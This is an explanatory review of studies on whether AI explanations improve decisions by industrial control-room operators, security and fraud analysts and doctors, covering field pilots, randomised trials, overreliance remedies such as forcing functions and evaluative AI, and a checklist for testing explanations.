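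Three of the five authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. Senoner, Bernhard Kratzwald and Torbjørn Netland founded EthonAI, whose software detects manufacturing defects, according to Startupticker.ch's *CHF 1.2 million to bring AI-powered quality management to manufacturing*. Tech.eu's *EthonAI secures €15.3M Series A for AI-Driven manufacturing analytics* (2024) dates the founding to 2021, the year of the factory experiment. Siemens later became a customer, and a Siemens manager says in Startupticker.ch's *EthonAI secures USD 6.8m in seed financing round* that several of the company's factories use EthonAI's tools. The researchers registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance and published their code, which makes selective reporting harder. Even so, an independent team needs to repeat a result this far above the average.

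### Control rooms are different

While the inspectors at Siemens had all the evidence in two photographs, a team of four or five operators at the Boxberg power station runs one unit by watching sensor readings spread over many screens. Each reading changes over time, and whether it is normal can depend on the other readings. Coal from different mines burns differently, and starting up or shutting down the plant also produces unusual readings.

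A fault may not appear on any screen. One Boxberg worker told Dix and colleagues that you might hear an engine making strange noises only when you stand in front of it. Control-room operators therefore often can't tell from an explanation whether an alarm is real, but the explanation can suggest where to send someone to look. How quickly a crew finds the fault may then be a better measure of success than whether the operator accepts the alarm.

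### Five kinds of explanation at Boxberg

The Boxberg dashboard offers five kinds of explanation. Three are the similar past anomalies, sensor shares and expected curves described earlier. The dashboard also lists the ordinary control-system alarms that went off during the anomaly and gives a short summary, which comes from a template with fixed rules. For example, the summary describes an anomaly score as "very high" if it is above the 75th percentile.

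In September 2023, the researchers demonstrated the dashboard to operators at a training centre and then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five operators' experience ranged from a few months to about 40 years. They rated each part from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"), and all five gave the sensor shares the highest rating. The operators also valued the alarm list, because they would otherwise have to search for the relevant alarms. The researchers had doubted that the list would add anything, since operators already have those alarms on their screens. The researchers added the written summary only after the interviews, so nobody rated it.

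The chart of sensor shares labelled sensors with an industry code. Experienced operators can read the code, but a young field worker who has to find the equipment might not understand it. The researchers later added a tool that decodes the names.

The operators were most worried about a button for confirming or rejecting anomalies. The researchers hoped to use the responses to retrain the detector, so a colleague who always clicked "object" could train it to stop reporting real faults.

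These interviews are useful for designing a dashboard, but they don't show that the dashboard improves decisions. It ran on exported data rather than in the live plant, and nobody measured whether operators found faults sooner or recognised false alarms more often. The people asking for the ratings had also built the dashboard, which may have led the operators to rate it more generously.

### Copper mining and paper making

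Operators at a copper mine and a paper-pulp mill had more trouble with scores for each sensor. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a forecasting tool with eight control-room operators at the mine and six at the mill. At the mine, the tool predicted the results of flotation, which separates copper from ore. At the mill, it predicted the kappa number, a measure of how well the pulping is going. A grid showed how important each sensor was to the forecast, and operators could open a sensor's readings to see which moments had mattered most.

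Most of the operators did not understand the grid at first. Once they did, it helped them decide which sensors to look at first, but those who knew less about AI often thought an "important" sensor's reading would cause the predicted change. Operators at the mill were confused that kappa was important for predicting kappa. Kappa makes little sense as a cause of itself, but a quantity's recent values often help predict its next one. The mine's model also used the day of the month, which operators don't consider when they think about flotation.

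Someone who mistakes a clue for a cause might adjust the wrong part of the process. Some operators made a more basic mistake and thought the tool could change the process itself, for example by adjusting the chemicals at the mine. An operator who believes this might wait for the tool to fix a problem that it can only predict.

The tool also showed the accuracy of its past forecasts as ranges. Some operators mistook these for the limits within which copper recovery or kappa should stay. Even after the researchers corrected this misunderstanding, operators generally did not use the ranges to judge how much to trust a forecast.

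To make sense of a forecast, the operators compared several sensors and looked for a familiar chain of causes, as they normally do. Their usual control systems let them plot several readings on one graph, but the new tool made them scroll between sensors and remember the values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone was not enough. They recommend letting operators explore the data in their own way and considering explanations based on cause and effect.

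The operators' different tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the Boxberg ratings, where sensor shares came first. The Boxberg chart helps operators locate an anomaly that is already happening, and a sensor with unusual readings is a natural place to start. The mine and mill operators wanted to know why a forecast was heading in a certain direction, which a list of useful clues does not explain. Both studies rely on what a few operators said away from their normal work, so neither can show which display would lead to better decisions.

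Both studies were part of EXPLAIN, a European research project. The project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, adds that operators often do not distinguish between a model and its explanation. They could therefore distrust a faithful explanation because the model's forecast was poor, or distrust a good model because its explanation was confusing.

### Simulated emergencies in Turin

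In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy and their partners measured how 47 chemical engineering students performed in a simulated control room. The students dealt with a series of failures at a simulated formaldehyde plant, such as a broken pressure control on a methanol tank. All of them had on-screen instructions for each alarm, and about half also had an AI suggestion box that named the likely cause and recommended an action, sometimes with an exact valve setting.

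Students with the suggestion box reacted sooner, recovered from the failures faster and reported a lower workload. However, they scored lower on situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening in the plant and what will happen next. Plant outcomes, such as shutdowns and overheating, were nearly the same in both groups. Someone who follows good advice quickly but understands less of the situation could struggle when the advice is wrong.

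The comparison group had no AI, so the experiment tests decision support in general, and the benefits could have come entirely from the recommended actions rather than the explanations. Within the AI group, students who rated the suggestions as easier to understand also had better situational awareness. Clear explanations may have helped them, or students who already understood the plant may have found the suggestions clearer.

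*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a related experiment on the same simulator with 92 participants, mostly students. It compared paper instructions, on-screen instructions, and on-screen instructions with AI suggestions. Adding the AI suggestions did not significantly change how participants rated the support they got from the instructions. Participants without colour-coded alarms, which require no AI, felt much less able to tell which alarms were urgent. The paper reports ratings and leaves the analysis of performance for later.

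### Nuclear operators

Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. A support system cut both errors and decision time by 25%. These benefits are substantial, but the experiment, like the Turin ones, tested the system as a whole and does not show what its explanations would add.

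Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, present a newer design that gives operators more to check. Its screen lists several possible diagnoses with the AI's confidence in each. A diagram colours the plant's systems red, orange or yellow according to how much they contributed to the diagnosis. A table shows whether the plant meets each official condition for starting the matching abnormal operating procedure. The screen also warns of faulty sensors and estimates how long the operators have before the reactor shuts down automatically.

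The table of conditions may be the most useful part for catching errors. If the AI diagnoses a leak but the plant meets none of the conditions for the leak procedure, the operator has a reason, independent of the AI's explanation, to doubt the diagnosis.

No operator has tested the screen yet. Cho and Lee plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure situational awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. To find out whether the explanations help, they would need an AI-only comparison that includes some wrong diagnoses. None of the Boxberg, mining, paper or Turin studies made that comparison.

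## Do explanations help security analysts?

Security researchers have come closer to comparing AI with and without explanations in real work. A team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States added explanations to a malware detector that analysts already used, and the analysts rarely opened them. Analysts seem much keener on language-model agents that gather evidence for them, but nobody has shown that these agents' explanations lead to better decisions.

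### What an analyst has to find out

Suppose an alarm reports that a computer on a university network has contacted a suspicious web address. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe how analysts at one university SOC investigate such an alarm:

1. Look up the outside address in threat-intelligence services, which record whether others have reported it as malicious.
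2. Search the network logs for the internal address that contacted it.
3. Find out which device had that internal address at the time, since the network lends addresses to different devices.
4. Look up the device's owner.

The analyst then decides whether the activity is harmless or needs escalating, and writes a report. Each search depends on the previous result, and the systems don't share data, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. The decision takes only a small part of the time.

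Feature scores might show that the form of the web address triggered the alert, but not whose computer contacted the site or whether that person had a good reason to do so.

### What practitioners ask for

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. Only two had the title of analyst, and seven were managers. Participants said that customers would throw out a tool that raised too many false alarms. They were more forgiving of missed attacks, because every tool misses some and another tool might catch them.

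Mink and colleagues conclude that a tool's accuracy still matters more for adoption than its lack of explanations. Their participant counts support this less clearly, since ten participants named accuracy as a factor in choosing tools and ten named usability, which included understanding the output.

Written rules were not always easier to understand than machine learning. An analyst can trace an alarm to the rule that raised it, but the rule may be complicated and someone else may have written it. One manager described staff tracking down a rule's author to ask what it meant.

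The researchers also showed participants examples of four kinds of explanation. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 thought each kind would help, so there was no clear favourite, but participants described different uses for them. Highlighted features and the model's confidence seemed useful mainly for checking whether the model was right. That suits developers and auditors, who can also use tools such as Trustee.

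To understand an attack, participants wanted more context, such as who was behind it, what had happened in similar cases and which addresses to block. One manager compared a machine-learning alarm to a car's check-engine light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do. The manager also warned that specific instructions are risky because a wrong one could make things worse. Another participant saw little need for them because the SOC already had approved procedures for common attacks.

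Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, found similar preferences in a survey of 248 SOC staff and interviews with 24. When first looking at an alarm, analysts wanted a short summary and the next steps, and they rarely mentioned using charts of feature scores. They also wanted to know what evidence, such as logs or past incidents, supported a confidence figure.

Participants were also willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is worrying if explanations can be convincing when the AI is wrong. But they were commenting on sample screens and texts, and the study did not measure how they would respond to real alarms.

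Some analysts need a better understanding of the model. *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* (2020) reports a study of six US Navy analysts who used two machine learning tools on a test network. The analysts did not clearly understand how the tools calculated their scores, and mistrusted or misused the tools as a result. A short lesson on what the scores mean might solve this without an explanation for every alarm.

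Analysts who can ask a language model anything often ask about the evidence they are examining. Ndichu and colleagues describe a ten-month field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The largest group, 31%, involved understanding, analysing or writing computer commands. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar command in a log needs to know what it does, regardless of why the detector flagged it.

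### Explanations that analysts rarely opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes the Sandia pilot, in which eleven working analysts decided whether to escalate alarms about suspicious files. An AI model had already classified each file as malicious, benign or uncertain. The researchers added a bar chart of Tree SHAP scores, with red bars for features typical of malware and green for those typical of harmless files. The software recorded the analysts' clicks and decisions before and after the chart was added.

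The analysts made little use of the charts, and their decisions did not become more accurate. One likely reason is that the model's verdict appeared in the main incident system, while the chart was in a separate file-scanning tool. The files were also difficult to judge, because other software had already dealt with the obvious malware. Analysts often saw cases where several accurate tools disagreed, and a chart explaining one tool's verdict could not show which tool was right.

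The pilot was a small before-and-after comparison, so a change in the mix of files could have hidden a benefit. It also can't show whether the charts would have helped analysts who read them carefully. But explanations can only help a hospital or company if staff open them, and the pilot tested whether analysts did so under real working conditions.

Reading an explanation also takes effort. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, report that explanations shift analysts' attention from the alarm to the explanation, so analysts still have mental work to do.

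### Two experiments with simulated alarms

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alarms, four in each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alarm | Mental workload, out of 100 |
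|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Participants did best when they saw the AI's confidence and could open a written rationale. The difference was not statistically significant when compared with counterfactuals, which let participants change details of the alarm and see whether the AI's recommendation changed. Counterfactuals took the most mental effort. Participants read the written rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them without much thought.

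Nobody judged alarms with only the AI's recommendation, so the experiment cannot show how much any of the explanations helped. The confidence display is the closest to that baseline. Adding the rationale to it raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, which is a large gain but only about 16 more correct decisions out of 96. Rajhans also does not report how people did when the AI was wrong, so the rationale could simply have persuaded them to follow the AI more often.

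The participants spent about 20 seconds on each alarm and did none of the searching that takes up most of an analyst's day. Rajhans, who works for the security software company Palo Alto Networks, recommends testing the results in larger field studies.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do better with less information. For a particular alarm, its program suggests which groups of network measurements to look at, such as packet counts or header details. The program learned this by imitating simulated analysts, which were programs trained to classify attacks. In simulations, its suggestions made the simulated analysts more accurate.

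The researchers then tested ContextBuddy with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alarms with all the measurements and four with only the ones ContextBuddy selected. With the selected measurements, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time per alarm fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

Participants saw SHAP scores in both conditions, so the gain came from showing less information, not from adding an explanation. They made 11 more correct decisions out of 52, and 7 of these were on ambiguous false alarms, which nobody had classified correctly with all the measurements on screen.

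When participants could switch between the selected measurements and the full set, their accuracy fell back to 65.4%. That part of the study always came last, so they may have been tired. Experienced analysts might also make better use of the extra data. Still, the result fits the interviewees' complaints about overload.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a further experiment, with 40 participants, but leaves running it to future work.

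### When an agent wrongly clears an email

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 167 professional analysts. It tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or other information. Each analyst judged 25 real emails. One group worked without AI. A second group saw the emails the agent considered malicious before the others, along with the agent's verdicts, a short written reason for each and a note on the agent's overall accuracy. A third group got the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

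The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For example, he changed the verdict on a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 to "not malicious" and attached a reason written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

| Email and agent's verdict | Correct without AI | Correct with verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 65% | 86% |
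| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 83% | 54% |

Analysts with the agent recognised many more harmless emails, but they missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Each person saw only one such email, so these percentages represent roughly 26 of 56 people with the agent and 9 of 52 without AI. The difference is still very unlikely to be due to chance. The small differences for emails that the agent flagged as malicious were not statistically significant.

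Every analyst who saw a verdict could also read the reason for it, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the verdict from that of the reason. The verdict appeared on the main screen, while the reason was in a separate text file that some analysts may never have opened. The trial does show that professionals followed a wrong verdict even though a written reason was available.

Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts should skip the emails the agent clears, because analysts tend to agree with it. He estimates that a team doing this would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent made no mistakes. About 83% of that gain would come from not reading the cleared emails, and 17% from the agent's verdicts and reasons.

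But the analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. With an agent that finds 80% of malicious emails, Bono estimates that the whole process would catch 70%, compared with 79% for analysts alone. The difference was not statistically significant after he adjusted for experience. A company would have to decide whether the time saved is worth the risk of missing more attacks.

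### An agent in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied an agent in daily use. Two doctoral students joined the SOC of a large American university as analysts for about 14 months. They handled ordinary alarms alongside their colleagues and built an agent, the SOC AI Companion, to take over the repetitive searches. In the last four months, experienced colleagues could choose to use it. Most of the SOC's analysts were students working 10 to 20 hours a week.

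An analyst starts by entering the number of a ticket, the SOC's record of an alarm. The agent runs the same kinds of searches a person would and shows each one on screen with its result. It can read records but not change them. It then drafts a report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommended action, which the analyst can edit before closing the ticket.

The researchers compared these drafts with the final reports for 108 tickets.

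| Part of the agent's draft | Tickets where the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 (91%) |
| Recommended action | 74 (69%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |

Analysts often kept the agent's research but rejected its recommendations. On 34 tickets, they removed the recommended action, usually leaving most of the draft as it was. Six analysts used the agent, but three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets, so the results mostly reflect those three people's habits.

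### How screenshots and layout changed its use

Analysts were reluctant to use the first version, which reported search results as text. The results were correct, but a language model can invent a result that looks real. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand, which removed any benefit.

The researchers then made the agent open the web page behind each search and attach a screenshot. The language model could produce only text, so analysts knew it had not made up the images. Analysts already put such screenshots in their own reports. They had used the agent on only three tickets in the four weeks before the change, but they used it on 105 over the next two months. They kept at least some of its screenshots on 90% of those tickets. In the last four weeks of tracking, analysts used the agent on nearly half of the SOC's tickets.

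Banstola and colleagues credit this growth mainly to evidence that analysts could check easily. The timing supports this explanation, but analysts were also getting used to the agent, and the researchers were available to help and kept improving the agent. There were only three earlier tickets, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from the screenshots.

The layout of the report seemed to matter too. Analysts could edit the agent's standing instructions, which set the order of its searches and the form of its report. The researchers wrote new default instructions that changed only the layout. They measured how closely each draft's wording matched the final report's, on a scale where a report rewritten from scratch still scores about 50%.

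| Instructions used | Tickets | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default with new layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Analyst's own | 55 | 98.2% |

These groups are not strictly comparable, because the analysts who wrote their own instructions may have been the most enthusiastic users. But the new layout did not change the agent's searches or reasoning, so some good drafts may have failed earlier only because of their format.

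Analysts rarely asked why the agent had reached its verdict. They sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and the researchers classified just one message as a request for an explanation. This may be because the agent's steps were already on screen.

### Disagreements and errors

The agent labeled 40 alarms uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same detection rule, which reacts to a service that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Using such a service could be a sign of an attack, but students often use one for their own projects. The analysts knew this, but it wasn't recorded in any of the systems the agent could search.

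In seven cases, the agent judged an alarm malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six judgement calls. In the clear error, the alarm included a link to a known piece of malware as background information, and the agent wrote as though it had found that malware on the computer. In four of the judgement calls, the firewall had already blocked the suspicious traffic.

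The agent also once invented a web address and listed it as suspicious. The address looked just like a real search result in the draft, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where it came from. Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts stayed alert, but one case is weak evidence of how often they would catch such an error.

High reuse does not show that the reports were accurate, because the analysts read the agent's draft before reaching their own verdicts and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. If the agent overlooked an attack and the analyst agreed that the alarm was harmless, the ticket would count as a success. Analysts also deleted the agent's expressions of uncertainty on 26 tickets. They may have had good reasons, as with the students' projects, but later readers of those reports will not see the agent's uncertainty.

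### How much time did it save?

Three analysts closed enough tickets for the researchers to compare their times with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Estimated time by hand | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | 15 minutes, or up to an hour for a new kind of alarm | About 40% |
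| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine alarms, 20 to 30 for complex ones | 10 minutes per ticket |

From these figures, Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time. The times with the agent include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger. But the study had no control group, and the analysts guessed how long the work took by hand and chose which tickets to give the agent. If they tended to choose easy ones, the agent would look faster than it was. For A5, the recorded times do not clearly show any saving.

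Analyst A2 said the agent left more time to examine each case in depth, and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Whether such reliance is safe depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often analysts notice its mistakes. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets, which would give the first real measure of the agent's accuracy.

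## What makes operators check an AI instead of deferring to it?

The phishing analysts who followed a wrong verdict had a written reason for it, but nothing made them read it. Researchers have therefore tried changing whether and when people see an AI's answer. These changes often make people reject more of the AI's mistakes, but people may also reject more correct answers or take longer.

### Thinking before looking

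A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them by carbohydrate content and flavour.

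Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Explained AI at once | Explained AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

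The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from each other. They made people better at catching the AI's errors but hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Even with a forcing step, people given a wrong suggestion did much worse than people who had no AI.

Participants found the systems with forcing steps more complex. Those who liked and trusted their system most also tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that let staff vote on an interface might increase overreliance.

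People who decide before seeing an AI's answer may still defer to it. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people chose meals suitable for diabetes, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. In the 203 cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the person switched to a wrong answer 94 times.

Participants then answered again with one of six additions: a written explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence, a request to rate their own confidence, questions from the AI, or a chart of past performance. Accuracy rose significantly when participants saw the AI's confidence, but not when they rated their own confidence or answered questions. The chart's effect was borderline, and the paper gives conflicting results for the two kinds of explanation. Only 18 participants used each addition.

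Experts can also rely too little on an AI. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

Radiologists can make their own judgment before seeing the AI's output because they read every image anyway. A plant engineer or security analyst usually looks at a case only after an alarm, so they already know the AI has flagged a problem. Their software could still hide the suggested diagnosis or severity until they record a first view. A compulsory 30-second wait for each alarm would add 50 minutes to a day with 100 alarms, and would be unworkable when many alarms go off at once.

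### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes a more radical change called "evaluative AI", in which the system need not recommend anything. It can rule out unlikely options. The operator picks a possibility to investigate and asks the system for the evidence for and against it.

Le and colleagues built a version that gives each piece of evidence a weight:

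$$\text{weight} = \ln \frac{\text{chance of this evidence if the possibility is true}}{\text{chance of this evidence if it is false}}$$

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so a positive weight supports the possibility and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 30% of pumps with a worn bearing vibrate as much as this one, compared with 3% of other pumps. The vibration then has a weight of ln 10, or 2.3, in favour of a worn bearing. If 20% of pumps with a worn bearing and 60% of others have a normal temperature, as this one does, the temperature has a weight of −1.1. The total of 1.2 multiplies the odds by about 3.3, assuming the two readings are independent once we know whether the bearing is worn. If 10% of such pumps have a worn bearing, the two readings raise the probability for this pump to 27%. An engineer who knows that the vibration sensor is loose could ignore its reading, which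 would lower the probability to about 4%.

In the main test, 302 lay participants classified house prices as low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence, without being told which price it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for a hidden recommendation | Evidence for every option |
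|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing people evidence for every option greatly reduced overreliance without taking significantly longer. But the AI was wrong about half the houses, which favours any method that makes people more sceptical. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, they would follow about 21 fewer wrong answers but reject about 59 more right ones. The right answers gained would equal those lost only if the AI were wrong about 24% of the time, even assuming everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one.

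The evidence can also mislead. For one house, the evidence favored a medium price so clearly that everyone comparing the options chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people see evidence for and against a conclusion. In the experiment, 375 lay participants in Germany estimated the chance that a person earned more than the median income. The evaluative group, who could press buttons to see the evidence, had an average squared error of 0.230, compared with 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.200 for people without AI. These differences were not statistically significant, but the evaluative group took 52 seconds per case, about 10 seconds longer than the recommendation-only group.

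Only 63% of the evaluative group opened both sets of evidence every time. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, which may partly explain their better result. The two studies also used different tasks and AI models.

Evaluative AI takes more effort, and decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation, as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges. It therefore suits important decisions that aren't rushed, such as planning cancer treatment, better than it suits a queue of security alarms. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a version for skin cancer, but Kornowicz notes that nobody had tested that tool with users.

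### Making the case for both diagnoses

*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), the experiment with similar cases mentioned earlier, tested a related approach. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. After recording a diagnosis, each doctor saw two similar cases that supported it and one with the opposite diagnosis, but no verdict from the AI. Cabitza and colleagues call such designs "frictional AI" because they deliberately make the decision a little harder.

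The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, correcting 11 mistakes and introducing 5. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Six of the ten specialists improved but none of the six trainees did, although the trainees rated the cases as more useful.

In *From Oracular to Judicial* (2025), Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues showed 16 spine surgeons and radiologists heatmaps supporting opposite diagnoses. Experienced readers became significantly more accurate on complex cases. Less experienced readers benefited less, perhaps because comparing the heatmaps was too demanding.

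Both experiments compared doctors' later diagnoses with their first ones, so a second look at the X-ray could account for some of the improvement. Neither experiment shows whether opposed explanations work better than an ordinary AI recommendation.

### Showing doubt, or giving no answer

A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 alarms marked 80% should be real. Operators can use calibrated figures to spend more time on doubtful alarms. But about 50 of every 1,000 alarms marked 95% will still be false, and operators can't tell which ones from the figure alone.

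Confidence displays have had mixed results. They helped in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a warning when the AI was unsure. Some operators at the copper mine and pulp mill misread the accuracy ranges.

A system can also list several possible answers. Kornowicz describes work by Cresswell and colleagues that used *conformal prediction*, which makes the list long enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. A long list indicates high uncertainty. In their experiment, these lists improved people's accuracy at classifying images.

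The AI can also abstain and leave doubtful cases to a person. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which the AI gave recommendations only when it was more likely to be correct, and people relied on it less when it was wrong. But abstaining moves work back to the operator. Analysts at the university SOC, for example, had to settle the alarms that their agent marked as uncertain.

Operators also need to judge how certain they are. DHInsights reports a study in which adding explanations written by a language model to the AI's prediction did not make physicians more accurate, but did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. This could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague.

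### Learning from outcomes

People may use explanations better if they find out afterwards whether the AI was right. A radiologist could learn, for example, that the software is reliable for large nodules but often mistakes ribs for small nodules.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Only 10 included conditions with feedback on outcomes. People and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when people got explanations but no feedback. They did 0.30 standard deviations better than that benchmark when people got both explanations and feedback, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations.

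This pattern is promising but weak evidence that feedback works, because none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

Feedback is also hard to provide at work. A cancer diagnosis can take weeks, serious pump failures are rare, and a security team may never discover an attack that it dismissed. If staff investigate only the alarms they believe, they will learn which of those were false but not which of the dismissed alarms were real. Training on old cases with confirmed outcomes, including dismissed alarms, would avoid this problem.

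### Who has tried these remedies?

Most of the evidence from professionals comes from medicine, where doctors have tried confidence displays, opposing explanations and deciding before they see the AI's advice. Security analysts have tested a confidence display with an optional written reason, and the mine and mill operators saw accuracy ranges. The experiments that made people wait, had them request the AI's advice or showed them evidence without a recommendation used lay participants. None of these experiments required participants to keep using a remedy through months of ordinary shifts.

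### How a better test reversed a result

Fraud analysts do a similar job to security analysts. In an experiment by Jesus and colleagues, three fraud analysts reviewed online purchases. Seeing a model's risk score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. The original experiment had raised the share of fraudulent purchases from the real 15% to 50%. Analysts could now also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

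The researchers also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue lost. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, including card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase costs about $80 on average, since the customer may pay another way or never return.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase |
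|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and risk score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score with Tree SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score with TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Score with LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score with random reasons | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |

This time, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations to the score slowed them down again without significantly improving any measure of their decisions, and the explanations did no better than randomly chosen reasons. Yet analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

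LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the largest loss. These differences could be chance, but they show why the choice of measure matters. Someone who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than any group of analysts, but would have caught no fraud.

The new measure cannot explain the whole reversal, because the accuracy results of the two experiments also conflicted. Several things changed at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. With only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, the result is also weak evidence about fraud teams in general.

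### Testing an explanation before relying on it

An organisation can apply the same lessons to its own alarms:

1. **Use real operators and cases.** Include the records and options they normally have, such as ordering another scan or escalating an alarm. Weight each mistake by the harm it would do.
2. **Compare with the AI alone.** Randomly assign operators or cases to the AI's output with or without the explanation. A group with random reasons can show whether the content matters, but only on old cases where nobody can get hurt.
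3. **Keep the AI's errors realistic.** Use the usual share of false alarms and missed problems, and include errors made with high confidence.
4. **Separate right outputs from wrong ones.** Count how often operators accept each, and compare novices with experts.
5. **Measure time per case.** Include searches, escalations and any work passed to colleagues.
6. **Repeat the test after several months.** Check whether operators still open the explanations and still catch errors.

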